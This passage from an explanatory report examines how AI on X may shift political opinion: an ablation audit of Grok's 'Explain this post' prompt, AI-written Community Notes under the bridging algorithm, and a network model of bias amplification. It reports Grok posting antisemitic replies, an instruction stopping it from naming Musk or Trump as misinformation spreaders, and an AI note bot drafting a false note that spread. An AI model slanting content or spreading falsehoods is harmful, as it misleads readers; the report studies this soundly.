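Displayed notes also tend to be on popular posts. In the 2026 sample, posts with one made up 3.3% of the total but received 5.3% of the likes. Counting posts therefore makes Grok's lead look larger than counting readers would. But the median doesn't reflect the few Grok replies that reach large audiences, and the figure of 44 comes from the feature's first three months. X has since begun to limit Grok's replies to paying subscribers when demand is high, according to Wack and Warren.

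None of these figures include the explanations people get from the button. Those explanations don't appear in the thread, so researchers can't collect them in the same way or count their readers.

### Testing "Explain this post" on abortion

To test the button, Tsirtsis and colleagues used the prompt template that xAI had published for it. The template asks Grok to explain the post at a given web address, sets out four guidelines for a good response and ends with formatting rules. The guidelines tell Grok to:

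- include only context, backstory or world events that are directly relevant and also surprising, informative, educational or entertaining;
- avoid stating the obvious;
- "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective";
- use relevant scientific studies and data, with priority for peer-reviewed research.

Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* explains that Elon Musk has promoted Grok as the most "based" chatbot, internet slang for the one least compromised by liberal dogma.

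The posts came from the same collection of 2016 tweets as those in the editing experiments. Tsirtsis and colleagues kept abortion posts that were still online, took no more than one from each account and balanced the two sides, which left 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. They sent each post's URL to grok-4-1-fast-reasoning through xAI's API, which lets developers connect their own software to a model. Grok could search X and the web. It wrote five explanations per post with three claims in each, for a total of 1,170 contextual claims.

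GPT-5.4 then classified each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral. Its instructions included 15 labelled examples, some of which state research findings and no opinion. For instance, a review that found a fetus is unlikely to feel pain until after the sixth month counts as supporting abortion, while a study that found more anxiety among women who had had an abortion counts as opposing it. The labels therefore record which side a claim helps, not whether it is true. Tsirtsis and colleagues do not report comparing the labels with human judgements, so GPT-5.4 may have mislabelled some claims.

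Grok's claims supported a post's side much more often than they opposed it, especially when the post was pro-life. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's side and 10% supported the other side. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post's side and 4% opposed it. The remaining claims were neutral.

Two differences between probabilities measure this imbalance. In the formulas, the vertical bar means "given":

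support bias = P(pro-life claim | pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-choice post)

opposition bias = P(pro-life claim | pro-choice post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-life post)

The support bias compares how often Grok agrees with each side's posts, and the opposition bias compares how often it contradicts them. Both are zero if Grok treats the sides alike and positive if it favours the pro-life side. The estimated support bias was 0.24 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.38), and the estimated opposition bias was 0.04 (0.01 to 0.08).

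In an explanation with three bullet points, a support bias of 0.24 means that a pro-life post gets about 0.7 more supportive points than a pro-choice post, which gets about one. The two measures also give the overall tilt. Because the sample has equal numbers of posts on each side, the share of all claims that are pro-life minus the share that are pro-choice equals half the sum of the two biases:

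(0.24 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.14

Pro-life claims therefore made up about 14 percentage points more of the total than pro-choice claims did.

The interval for the support bias is wide despite the 1,170 claims, because they are about only 78 posts and claims about the same post resemble one another. The posts themselves could also have caused some of the imbalance. If the pro-life posts happened to contain more statements that a search could back up, and the pro-choice posts more jokes, even an impartial explainer would have a positive support bias.

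### Removing one guideline at a time

Tsirtsis and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to find out what that part does. They repeated the experiment four times, leaving out a different guideline each time, and compared the results with those from the full template. The posts, the model and the judge stayed the same, so differences between the two sides' posts can't explain a change in bias.

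The guideline to include only relevant context made Grok's claims more neutral, while the guideline to use scientific studies made them less so. Adding the guideline about mainstream narratives to the other three produced many more pro-life claims and fewer pro-choice and neutral ones. It increased the support bias by 0.20 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.28) and the opposition bias by 0.05 (0.02 to 0.08). No other guideline significantly increased both biases.

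Without this guideline, neither bias was statistically significant. Subtracting the guideline's effects from the original estimates leaves a support bias of about 0.04 and an opposition bias close to zero. Most of the imbalance came from this one line of the template, though a sample of 78 posts is too small to rule out a slight remaining tilt.

It is less certain which words in that line caused the imbalance. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) attributes it to an instruction to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". Those words are the most likely cause, but the ablation removed the whole guideline, which also included the word "based". That word could have contributed if Grok has learned its political meaning. Removing each phrase separately would show which were responsible.

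The guideline might also have a different effect without the other three. For example, instructions to challenge the mainstream and to find scientific studies could together lead Grok to look for studies that support an unpopular view.

### Whether the tilt was deliberate

The guideline mentions neither abortion nor a political side, but it could produce a pro-life tilt if Grok treats the pro-choice position as mainstream and therefore looks for claims against it. On a subject where Grok treats the conservative view as mainstream, the same guideline might produce a liberal tilt. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested only abortion, so nobody knows whether this would happen.

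Similar wording may have had unintended effects before. In May 2025, xAI said that someone had changed the public reply bot's instructions without authorisation, and it published Grok's prompts in response (Neowin, *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*). Around the same time, Grok questioned established facts about the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that this may have been a side effect of an instruction to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives". The evidence is weak because Grok itself supplied the text of that instruction.

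Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic replies. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduced an explanation from the @grok account. According to this explanation, one cause was an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user, which led Grok to reinforce views already in a thread, including hateful ones. That instruction didn't favour a political side either.

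Other changes had a more obvious purpose. Platformer reports that in February 2025 a new instruction briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and reversed the change. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in July the company told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. A spokesperson later told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence".

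A pro-life tilt would fit that ambition, but the ambition doesn't prove that anyone wrote the guideline to influence the abortion debate. xAI's updates also haven't all moved Grok in the same political direction. The New York Times tested Grok with questions from an ideology survey, according to the data visualisation site FlowingData. By 11 July 2025, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

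*How to stop AI chatbots going rogue*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, argues that changing a prompt without changing the training data alters a model's style but nothing fundamental. The ablation is evidence against this for "Explain this post", because one guideline changed which claims the explanations contained. Full Fact also warns that such rules are very hard to test, since no engineer can consider every combination of inputs. A company could easily miss a bias on one topic if it never compared explanations of posts from opposing sides.

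Whatever the motive, X can change a line like this without training a new model, and the change can affect every explanation the button gives. The audit had no human readers, so it didn't measure how much such a change would affect readers' opinions. A single explanation would probably change attitudes less than the summaries in the search experiment on health issues did, because Grok's explanations were less one-sided, with many neutral claims, and appear alongside the original post.

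### The test version and the live button

The audit used a replica of the feature that followed the published template and produced three bullet points, as the live button does, but X could be using a different model or unpublished instructions. In July 2025, Willison found that one of the lines xAI blamed for the antisemitic replies had never appeared in its published prompts, which the company was updating by hand.

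SpaceXAI, as xAI now calls itself, had last changed its public collection of prompts on GitHub on 18 November 2025, according to a September 2026 capture of the page. The company may have left the guideline in place since then or changed it without updating the public copy. The Next Web's *AI writing tools can subtly steer public opinion, Oxford study finds* (2026), a report on the audit from July, contains no response from X or xAI.

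Results from Grok's API may not match what ordinary users see. In a later experiment, the research studio Convovo, led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 through the API to choose a candidate in almost 500 American election races. Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, but the consumer app declined to answer (Сизов, 2026, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*).

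Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) adds that without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases. The researchers also found extra instructions hidden from the user in some of its requests. Search results and hidden instructions could also affect Grok's explanations of abortion posts, even if the published template matched the live one.

The age of the tweets adds to the uncertainty. A search for context on a post from 2016 may find years of later commentary, while a search on a post from this morning may find only a few news reports and other people's reactions. A test of the live button would need to use recent posts from both sides of several debates and record the explanations as readers receive them.

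## Community Notes written by AI and rated by people

X shows a Community Note only after other contributors, including people who usually disagree with one another, rate it helpful. The same rule applies to notes written by AI, whereas Grok's answers to the "Explain this post" button reach users without anyone else approving them. By June 2026, one AI writer run by X's own team was producing about half of the notes shown. If its notes favored one side, readers would depend on the raters to keep those notes from being shown.

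### How a note gets shown

Contributors rate each proposed note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared X's current scoring rule, the bridging algorithm, with the majority rule that it replaced in February 2022. Under the old rule, a note appeared if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful, so one political camp could push a note through if enough of its members turned up. The bridging algorithm instead predicts every rating as a sum:

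predicted rating = *μ* + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤ* × *fₙ*

*μ* is the overall mean, and the rater intercept *iᵤ* is higher for people who tend to rate any note as helpful. The rater factor *fᵤ* and the note factor *fₙ* represent viewpoints, and their product is positive when the two match. The note intercept *iₙ* measures how helpful people find the note regardless of their viewpoint. Software estimates all these values together to best fit the actual ratings, without using data on raters' politics. Raters who consistently disagree get factors of opposite sign. On X, negative factors mostly belong to left-leaning raters and positive ones to right-leaning raters.

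Whether a note appears depends only on its intercept. Bertani and colleagues put the threshold at 0.40, and *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure. X's live system also makes adjustments that the formula leaves out. X labels a note "not helpful" if its intercept is clearly negative, and notes in between need more ratings.

Suppose that 90 left-leaning people (factor −1) and 10 right-leaning people (factor 1) rate two notes. The overall mean is 0.4 and every rater intercept is 0. Everyone on the left rates note A helpful and everyone on the right rates it unhelpful. For note B, 81 people on the left and 9 on the right rate it helpful, and the rest rate it unhelpful. Both notes have 90% approval, so both would have passed the majority rule.

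| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters' average | 0.4 + *iₙ* − *fₙ* = 1 | 0.4 + *iₙ* − *fₙ* = 0.9 |
| Right-leaning raters' average | 0.4 + *iₙ* + *fₙ* = 0 | 0.4 + *iₙ* + *fₙ* = 0.9 |
| Note factor *fₙ* | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note intercept *iₙ* | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Result | Not shown | Shown |

The note factor accounts for most of note A's popularity, because the people who like the note share a viewpoint. The real calculation also penalises large values, which pulls every intercept towards zero. A note with few ratings can't overcome that pull, however good it is. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to appear.

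### How AI writers took over half the notes

Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on Community Notes at X, proposed in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that people and language models submit notes to the same pool but only people rate them. They argued that trust in a note depends on who evaluates it rather than who drafts it, and suggested using the ratings to train better AI writers. They also warned that models might learn to write persuasive but wrong notes, human writers might lose interest, notes might converge on one inoffensive style, and the volume might overwhelm the raters.

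X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that by mid-November, a bot with the pseudonym Zesty Walnut Grackle had written 1,143 notes and was the most prolific contributor on the site. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to the online publication Indicator.

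Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who all work on the system at SpaceXAI, describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Anyone can apply to run an AI writer. X supplies feeds of candidate posts, chosen largely by how many users have requested a note or asked something like "@grok is this true?". The number of notes an AI writer may submit depends on its success rate, which is the number of its recent notes that were displayed minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by its total number of recent notes. A writer with a rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with a rate of 20% may submit 500.

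SpaceXAI's own AI note writer, the Community Writer, first uses a model to predict which posts are likely to end up with a displayed note. Two versions of Grok, one of them specially trained on Community Notes data, then research the post and draft notes. Other models discard drafts that raters would probably not approve, and a final model deletes submitted notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, and its notes received 22% of all ratings.

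Miller and colleagues say AI writers have supported 86.0% growth in the number of notes displayed per day between September 2025 and September 2026. This figure compares the combined total for people and AI before and after AI writers arrived, so it doesn't isolate what AI added. If AI still wrote at least 52% of displayed notes in September 2026, people wrote at most 0.48 × 1.86 = 0.89 times as many displayed notes per day as before, a fall of at least 11%. AI may have displaced some human notes, or people may already have been leaving. Indicator found that the number of people writing notes each month fell by 8.4% in 2025.

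Miller and colleagues argue that AI notes add to human ones, because 42% of the posts with a displayed note had no human proposal. They infer that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. But when the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time, so some of the posts without a human note might have had one if the AI had been slower.

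### AI and human notes on the same posts

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They used 108,169 ratings to compare the 1,614 notes it submitted with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same set of posts.

Their system had Grok-4-fast search the web and X for evidence on each flagged post, with instructions to look for sources from across the political spectrum. GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note. It skipped 29.0% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and 6.9% for lack of evidence. It wrote notes for the rest, and automatic checks tested their links, their length and whether the text sounded like opinion.

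X displayed 18.02% of human notes and 13.07% of AI notes, but these raw figures don't account for the AI's later start. The AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, while people could start at once. On posts with both kinds of note, the human one came first 66.0% of the time. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22, and the scoring penalises notes with few ratings.

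To remove this disadvantage, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored higher than the human notes, with an average intercept of 0.21 against 0.18. They also crossed the display threshold slightly more often (2.40% against 1.89%), but that difference could be due to chance. The AI's advantage is real but small. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, 71.0% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the rest.

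In Li and Bakker's statistical model, which adjusts for differences between individual raters and notes, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes, on the scale from 0 to 1, among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. A version of the model that treats viewpoint as a continuous scale implies that raters with a factor above roughly 0.55, well to the right, preferred the human notes. Li and Bakker describe the AI's advantage as extending across the political spectrum, which matches the simple averages, but the gain among right-leaning raters matters most because the system depends on agreement between raters with different viewpoints.

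R Street Institute, a think tank, studied 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026 in *AI Writers on Community Notes*. Its raw figures contradict Li and Bakker's, with X displaying 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. The choice of posts probably explains much of the contradiction. R Street Institute counted human notes on any post, including obscure ones that few raters see, whereas Li and Bakker looked at posts that many users had already flagged. Human notes succeeded about twice as often in Li and Bakker's sample as in R Street Institute's, which fits this explanation.

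Both studies found that AI writers tend to write unnecessary notes, often because they take a joke or an opinion literally. Raters can tag a note with reasons for their rating. Compared with human notes, raters in Li and Bakker's data were more likely to call AI notes unnecessary (36.6% against 25.7%) but less likely to call them argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%). In one of R Street Institute's examples, a note correctly explained where a meme character came from, but the post was a joke about pop culture.

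### Notes revised after human feedback

In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes. Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may then write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions written for 10,600 posts up to early May.

About 40% of the suggestions challenged a claim. Grok adopted 37.7% of criticisms of sources, the highest share for any type of suggestion, but only 1.2% of value judgements. Final versions scored higher than first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more. De and colleagues attribute the improvement to the feedback. However, Grok is quicker to replace a note that raters have rejected, and a note whose first score was low by chance will tend to score higher next time even if the new version is no better. Also, only 40.9% of the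 people who rated the first version rated the second, so the scores come largely from different people. To test whether the revisions improve the notes, an experiment would need to give the same raters revised and unrevised notes in random order.

Despite the revisions, only 1.8% of collaborative notes were displayed, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. This doesn't mean that collaboration makes notes worse, because the median collaborative note had only five raters, too few for most notes to appear, and those raters held more polarised positions than raters elsewhere on the system. Three quarters of the posts with collaborative notes had no other kind of note, so they may have been harder to check or less widely seen. Some contributors objected to using AI for notes at all, and their complaints made up 4.8% of the suggestions.

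### What the ratings can miss

The ratings seem able to block one-sided wording. R Street Institute describes a filter that holds back a note if its early support comes mostly from one side, even when a majority of raters like it. An AI that wrote like a partisan would stop reaching readers and then lose its quota of notes. The tools that rewrite posts or summarise articles don't have to pass a test like this.

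But raters judge one note at a time, so their ratings don't show whether the AI corrects both sides evenly. If politicians from each of two parties published 100 misleading posts, and an AI wrote accurate, neutral notes on 60 from one party and 20 from the other, both camps could approve all 80 notes. Readers would still conclude that one party misleads people three times as often. Users' requests determine which posts the Community Writer considers, and it chooses among them by predicting which will end up with an approved note, so an imbalance could arise without anyone intending it. Indicator reports that the bots' topics and languages already reflect how their operators set them up. R Street Institute warns that a few high-volume operators could introduce a consistent slant, but its breakdown by topic doesn't show whose posts they correct.

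Raters from both camps can also approve a false note if they share the false belief, and a model trained on past ratings will learn to write more notes like it. In a 2024 study cited by Miller and colleagues, Allen and colleagues judged 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, which suggests that such errors were rare on that subject. The study was published before AI began writing notes.

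The algorithm also accounts for only one line of disagreement. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X represents each viewpoint with a single number to avoid finding false patterns in sparse data. In a dispute that cuts across left and right, such as one between two countries, a large national majority among the raters could get a note approved, much as a party could under the old rule.

Agreement between camps is a less reliable sign of a note's quality if people rate strategically. In September 2022, X began tying the right to write notes to how often a person's ratings match the final outcome. Alimohammadi and colleagues studied 1,202 raters before and after the change. The correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53, and controversial topics attracted relatively fewer notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that raters in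 the minority were conforming to protect their standing. The raters might also have become more fair-minded, as the bridging algorithm was meant to encourage. Bertani and colleagues found that polarisation among contributors began to decline in March 2022, right after the algorithm changed and months before the new incentive, so conformity probably doesn't fully explain the shift.

AI notes also take up raters' time. R Street Institute counted 277,282 times that people flagged AI notes as unnecessary over seven months, which at a minute and a half each comes to about 6,900 hours of volunteer work. The Community Writer saves raters some of this time by deleting weak notes early, but that leaves the decision to a handful of people. These figures don't show whether tired raters become careless.

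A rejected note can also do harm. In 2025, Zesty Walnut Grackle drafted a false note about a video of a "No Kings" protest. Raters never approved it, but it spread through screenshots and a senator's post, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

### Whether AI notes change what readers believe

None of these studies of AI-written notes measured what readers believed after seeing one. Li and Bakker measured the judgements of raters, who volunteer to check other people's posts. Miller and colleagues counted notes and views. De and colleagues measured helpfulness scores and speed, and left the effect on likes and reposts to later work.

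There is better evidence on what readers do. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts dropped by 46% after a note appeared, according to a summary by Miller and colleagues. People may hold back from sharing a post because the note convinced them, or because they don't want to be seen sharing something with a correction attached. Telling these apart would take an experiment that showed people the same posts with an AI note, a human note or no note, and asked what they believed before and after. To test the effect of a slant in which posts get notes, the experiment would also have to show some people a whole feed in which one party's posts received most of the notes.

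## How small shifts in posts could move opinion across a network

The experiments on edited posts, autocomplete and summaries measured a single step, in which an AI changed a text or a text changed a person's opinion. On a social network these steps repeat, because a reader whose opinion has shifted slightly writes the next post from the new position, the AI edits that post too, and other people read the result. Tsirtsis and colleagues built a mathematical model of this loop and found that it can multiply the AI's bias several times over. The size of the effect depends largely on how strongly people let others' opinions influence their own, which nobody has measured on these platforms.

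### How people influence one another in the model

In the simplest models of opinion, everyone repeatedly moves to the average of what the people around them think. Kozitsin (2020), in *Opinion Dynamics of Online Social Network Users*, points out that a connected population of this kind normally ends in complete agreement, which real populations don't. In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a model that avoids this by tying each person permanently to their initial opinion:

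new opinion = *s* × initial opinion + (1 − *s*) × average perceived opinion of neighbours

Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). A person's neighbours are the people whose posts influence them, and some can have more influence than others. Stubbornness, *s*, is the weight a person gives to their initial opinion.

Suppose a parent starts with an opinion of 0.3 on AI in schools, has a stubbornness of 0.4 and reads posts by neighbours whose opinions average 0.6. Her new opinion is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.48. If her neighbours' opinions stay the same, hers stays at 0.48, because the formula always uses her initial 0.3, not her latest opinion. If their average changes, her opinion moves by 60% of that change.

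The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes a person's initial opinion as private and fixed, and their changing opinion as the one they express. On that reading, people in the model never entirely change their minds. If their neighbours stopped influencing them, they would go back to expressing their initial opinions.

### The AI as an unseen neighbour

Tsirtsis and colleagues placed an AI between what people think and what their neighbours perceive. In the simplest version, it turns an opinion *x* into

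*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*v*

Here *v* is the position the AI treats as neutral, and *m*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the original opinion that remains. If *m* is 0.9 and *v* is 0.8, a post at 0.4 moves to 0.44, a post at 0.8 doesn't change, and a post at 0.9 moves to 0.89. The same function can describe a tool like "Explain this post", where *x* is the opinion in the post and *f*(*x*) is the opinion that the AI's added context supports.

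Putting *f* into the first formula splits each person's new opinion into three parts:

new opinion = *s* × initial opinion + (1 − *s*)*m* × neighbours' actual average + (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*) × *v*

With a stubbornness of 0.3 and *m* at 0.9, the weights are 30% for the initial opinion, 63% for the neighbours and 7% for *v*. The result would be the same if the AI did nothing and everyone had an extra neighbour with 7% of the influence and a constant opinion of 0.8, which is why Tsirtsis and colleagues call the AI an "invisible neighbor". Unlike human neighbours, who differ from person to person and can change their minds, this one is the same for everybody and has a fixed opinion, so its influence doesn't cancel out across the population.

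### When the network amplifies the bias

The one-off bias is the average shift the AI makes in a single pass over everyone's initial opinions. If the average initial opinion is *a*, the one-off bias is

*B* = (1 − *m*)(*v* − *a*)

Let *d* be the shift in the population's average once opinions have settled. At that point, the neighbours' actual opinions are *d* higher than they would have been. The AI passes on *m* × *d* of this and adds *B*, and people give the result a weight of 1 − *s*. So *d* = (1 − *s*)(*md* + *B*), which rearranges to

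*d* = *B* × (1 − *s*) / (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*))

The fraction after *B* is the amplification factor. It holds if everyone is equally stubborn, every post passes through the AI, and everyone has the same total influence on other people. The last condition holds among friends who influence each other equally, but not in a network that includes a celebrity with a million followers.

If a population has an average opinion of 0.40 and a stubbornness of 0.3, and an AI has *m* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.8, the one-off bias is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. In the first round, people perceive an average of 0.44 but move only to 0.428, because they hold on to their initial opinions to some extent. They then write posts that reflect the new average, and the AI raises those too, so the average reaches 0.446 in the second round and 0.457 in the third. Each step is 63% as large as the one before. The amplification factor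 is 0.7 / 0.37, or 1.89, so the average settles at about 0.476.

If stubbornness is 0.7, the factor is only 0.41 and the average settles at about 0.416. In this case the network dampens the bias, and the final shift of 0.016 is less than half the shift the AI made to the posts.

The factor exceeds 1 only if *m*(1 − *s*) is greater than *s*. When *m* is 0.9, this requires stubbornness (*s*) below about 0.47. Since *m* is always less than 1, there is no amplification when people give their initial opinions at least half the weight.

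### Simulations on Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus

Real networks don't meet the formula's conditions, so Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on networks from Twitter (81,306 users and about 1.8 million follower connections), Facebook (4,039 users) and Google Plus (107,614 users). They replaced the straight-line function with a separate curve for each topic, fitted to posts that Gemma-3-12b-it had edited, so the simulated AI treated mild and strong posts as the real model had.

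Only the connections came from real users. The researchers assigned the opinions at random, with one group centred on 0.75 and the other on 0.25, and drew each person's stubbornness from a narrow range around a chosen average. In the main comparisons, 60% of users were "AI adopters", who put every post through the model, and the rest never did. The team ran each simulation 20 times, with 100 rounds per run.

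In one set of simulations on abortion, 40% of users leaned in favour and average stubbornness was 0.3. Without AI, the population's average opinion stayed on the "against" side, but it moved toward "in favour" as more users adopted AI. Across topics, average opinion shifted further in the direction of the AI's editing bias when that bias was stronger. The shift was also larger when people were less stubborn, and largest when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side. Results were similar for Facebook and Google Plus.

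In the most amplified case on the Twitter network, the long-run shift was 8.9 times the one-off bias. A ratio like this can be large because the one-off bias is small. The table illustrates this with the straight-line model. It keeps the starting average at 0.40 and *v* at 0.8, lowers stubbornness to 0.1, and varies only how heavily the AI edits.

| Share of the original opinion that survives (*m*) | One-off bias | Amplification factor | Final shift | Final average |
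|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 8.3 | 0.033 | 0.433 |
| 0.90 | 0.040 | 4.7 | 0.189 | 0.589 |
| 0.50 | 0.200 | 1.6 | 0.327 | 0.727 |

The AI that edits posts most lightly has the largest amplification factor (the ratio of long-run shift to one-off bias) but the smallest effect on opinion. The network amplifies a strong AI's influence less because the first pass has already pulled opinions most of the way. With the fitted curves, the ratio can also mislead when upward and downward edits nearly cancel out, because the one-off bias is then close to zero and even a modest long-run shift is a huge multiple of it. A regulator or platform can therefore learn very little from the ratio without also knowing the absolute shift.

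The average opinion stabilised in the simulations, but on the Twitter and Google Plus networks some people's opinions kept changing for as long as the simulation ran, unless stubbornness was high. On the Facebook network, individual opinions stabilised too.

### How well the assumptions hold

The model's predictions depend heavily on the number used for people's stubbornness, which the simulations assume. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), experiments have validated the Friedkin-Johnsen model for small and medium-sized groups. A network of 80,000 people who mostly don't know one another may work differently.

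Research on advice gives a rough idea of how stubborn people are. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people who made an estimate, heard someone else's and could then revise their own. On average, they moved 32% of the way towards advice that seemed poor, 37% towards neutral advice and 48% towards advice that seemed good. If we treat the weight they kept on their own estimates as stubbornness, the values are 0.68, 0.63 and 0.52, all too high for the network to amplify anything. At 0.63, the AI in the worked example would move the average by only 0.022.

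The comparison is loose because those people heard advice once, while a social media user may see dozens of posts on the same subject. But people also give up an estimate more easily than a view on abortion. A stubbornness of 0.3 looks low for contested politics and would need good evidence to support it.

In the simulations, adopters use the AI for every post and never stop, whereas LinkedIn withdrew its rewriting button after little more than two years. In the straight-line model, if the AI edited a random tenth of posts instead of all of them, the final shift in the worked example would fall from 0.076 to 0.009. People can also use several AI systems, though that would make less difference if the systems shared a slant, as most of the models in the editing experiments did.

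Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations in which behaviour changes over time. A person became less stubborn as their neighbours' apparent opinions moved away from that person's initial opinion, and less likely to use AI as their own opinion became stronger. The average opinion moved further in the AI's direction when opinionated people gave up AI more readily, and less far when stubbornness fell more easily. Both results are puzzling, because one would expect less AI use to mean less bias, and lower stubbornness made the shift larger in the main simulations. The paper doesn't explain either result, so it's hard to know which of the main findings would hold under more realistic behaviour.

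The model assumes that nobody unfollows anyone and that people have no sources outside the network. AI mediation may itself change who talks to whom. Friends also tend to agree with one another more than they would if opinions were assigned at random. This agreement wouldn't affect the average in the straight-line formula, but it could matter with the fitted curves, where the AI's effect depends on the starting opinion.

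A bigger problem is that the model leaves out other influences on people's views, such as television, newspapers, family conversations and events. If half of the influence of neighbours' posts in the worked example came instead from sources that the AI doesn't alter and that stay at 0.40, the final shift would drop from 0.076 to 0.020. The effect falls by almost three quarters because halving the influence of posts weakens both the initial shift and each later round in which neighbours pass it on. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that future work should study AI mediation together with traditional media and outside events.

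The model assumes that people always move towards their neighbours' apparent opinions, and that they move further when the gap is wider. Kozitsin tested this on 1.66 million users of VKontakte, the Russian social network, by estimating their attitudes to President Putin from the accounts they followed in February, July and December 2018. Many users shifted towards their friends' opinions, but others shifted away. Shifts towards friends were relatively unlikely when users' opinions were either very close to their friends' or very far from them.

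If this holds for AI-edited posts, a more emphatic post could win over readers in the middle and repel those with opposing views, so average opinion might barely move while the population became more divided. The evidence is far from decisive because subscriptions are an indirect measure of opinion, nobody randomly assigned friends, and Kozitsin shows that the same pattern could arise without any attraction or repulsion between people.

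Readers notice the AI's changes, since AI-assisted writers seemed slightly more extreme to them, but they may discount a friend's sudden enthusiasm or keep their own view. An unintended slant may also be too weak to persuade anyone. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which people talked with AI models about politics. Models told to argue for a side moved people towards it. Models without such instructions had no detectable effect, and the confidence interval ruled out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

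That result counts against the network argument, which depends on a slant having some effect at each step even when nobody instructed the AI to adopt it. It doesn't refute the argument, because a reader may respond differently to one informative chatbot than to 20 acquaintances who all seem more supportive of gun control.

### Whether small effects accumulate

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether a small effect becomes important when it is repeated many times. They usually start from a 1985 paper by Robert Abelson about baseball. A player's skill explains only about 0.3% of the variation in whether he gets a hit in a single turn at bat, yet over a season, skilled players get noticeably more hits. Götz and colleagues extended this reasoning in 2022, arguing that small effects in psychology become meaningful at scale and over time. A reply, *Are Small Effects the Indispensable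 Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, objects that this claim needs evidence, or at least reasoning that someone could prove wrong, because otherwise it would make any small effect look important.

Berggren and Flake (2026), in *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term*, show why baseball is a poor model for most of psychology. Abelson predicted hits from players' true batting averages, so over enough turns at bat, chance cancels out and the outcome matches the predictor. Most outcomes have other lasting causes, which don't cancel out. For example, suppose an effect accounts for 0.3% of the variation on one occasion, other stable causes account for 20%, and the rest is chance. In the long run, the effect's share rises to 0.3 / 20.3, or about 1.5%, rather than approaching 100% as it does in baseball.

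This calculation concerns differences between people, whereas an AI with a directional bias pushes the whole population the same way. Such a bias could shift the average opinion while explaining almost none of the variation between individuals. The other part of Berggren and Flake's argument, that mechanisms such as habituation can shrink an effect over time, applies more directly. Habituation means that people respond less to something they have seen often, so readers who see a hundred gushing posts may stop taking enthusiasm as a sign of conviction.

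Shifts in opinion also fade, so repeated shifts don't simply add up. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If 40% of any shift remains after each month and people get one push of the same size every month, the total levels off at 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the effect of a single push. More frequent pushes would add up to more, provided that people didn't get used to them.

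Research on video games and aggression offers evidence against the argument that small effects add up. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?* pooled studies that followed young people over time and found smaller effects in the longer studies. An earlier meta-analysis had found some sign of the opposite, but only with a statistical method less suited to such varied studies. Games aren't political posts, but the case shows that effects that could plausibly accumulate may not.

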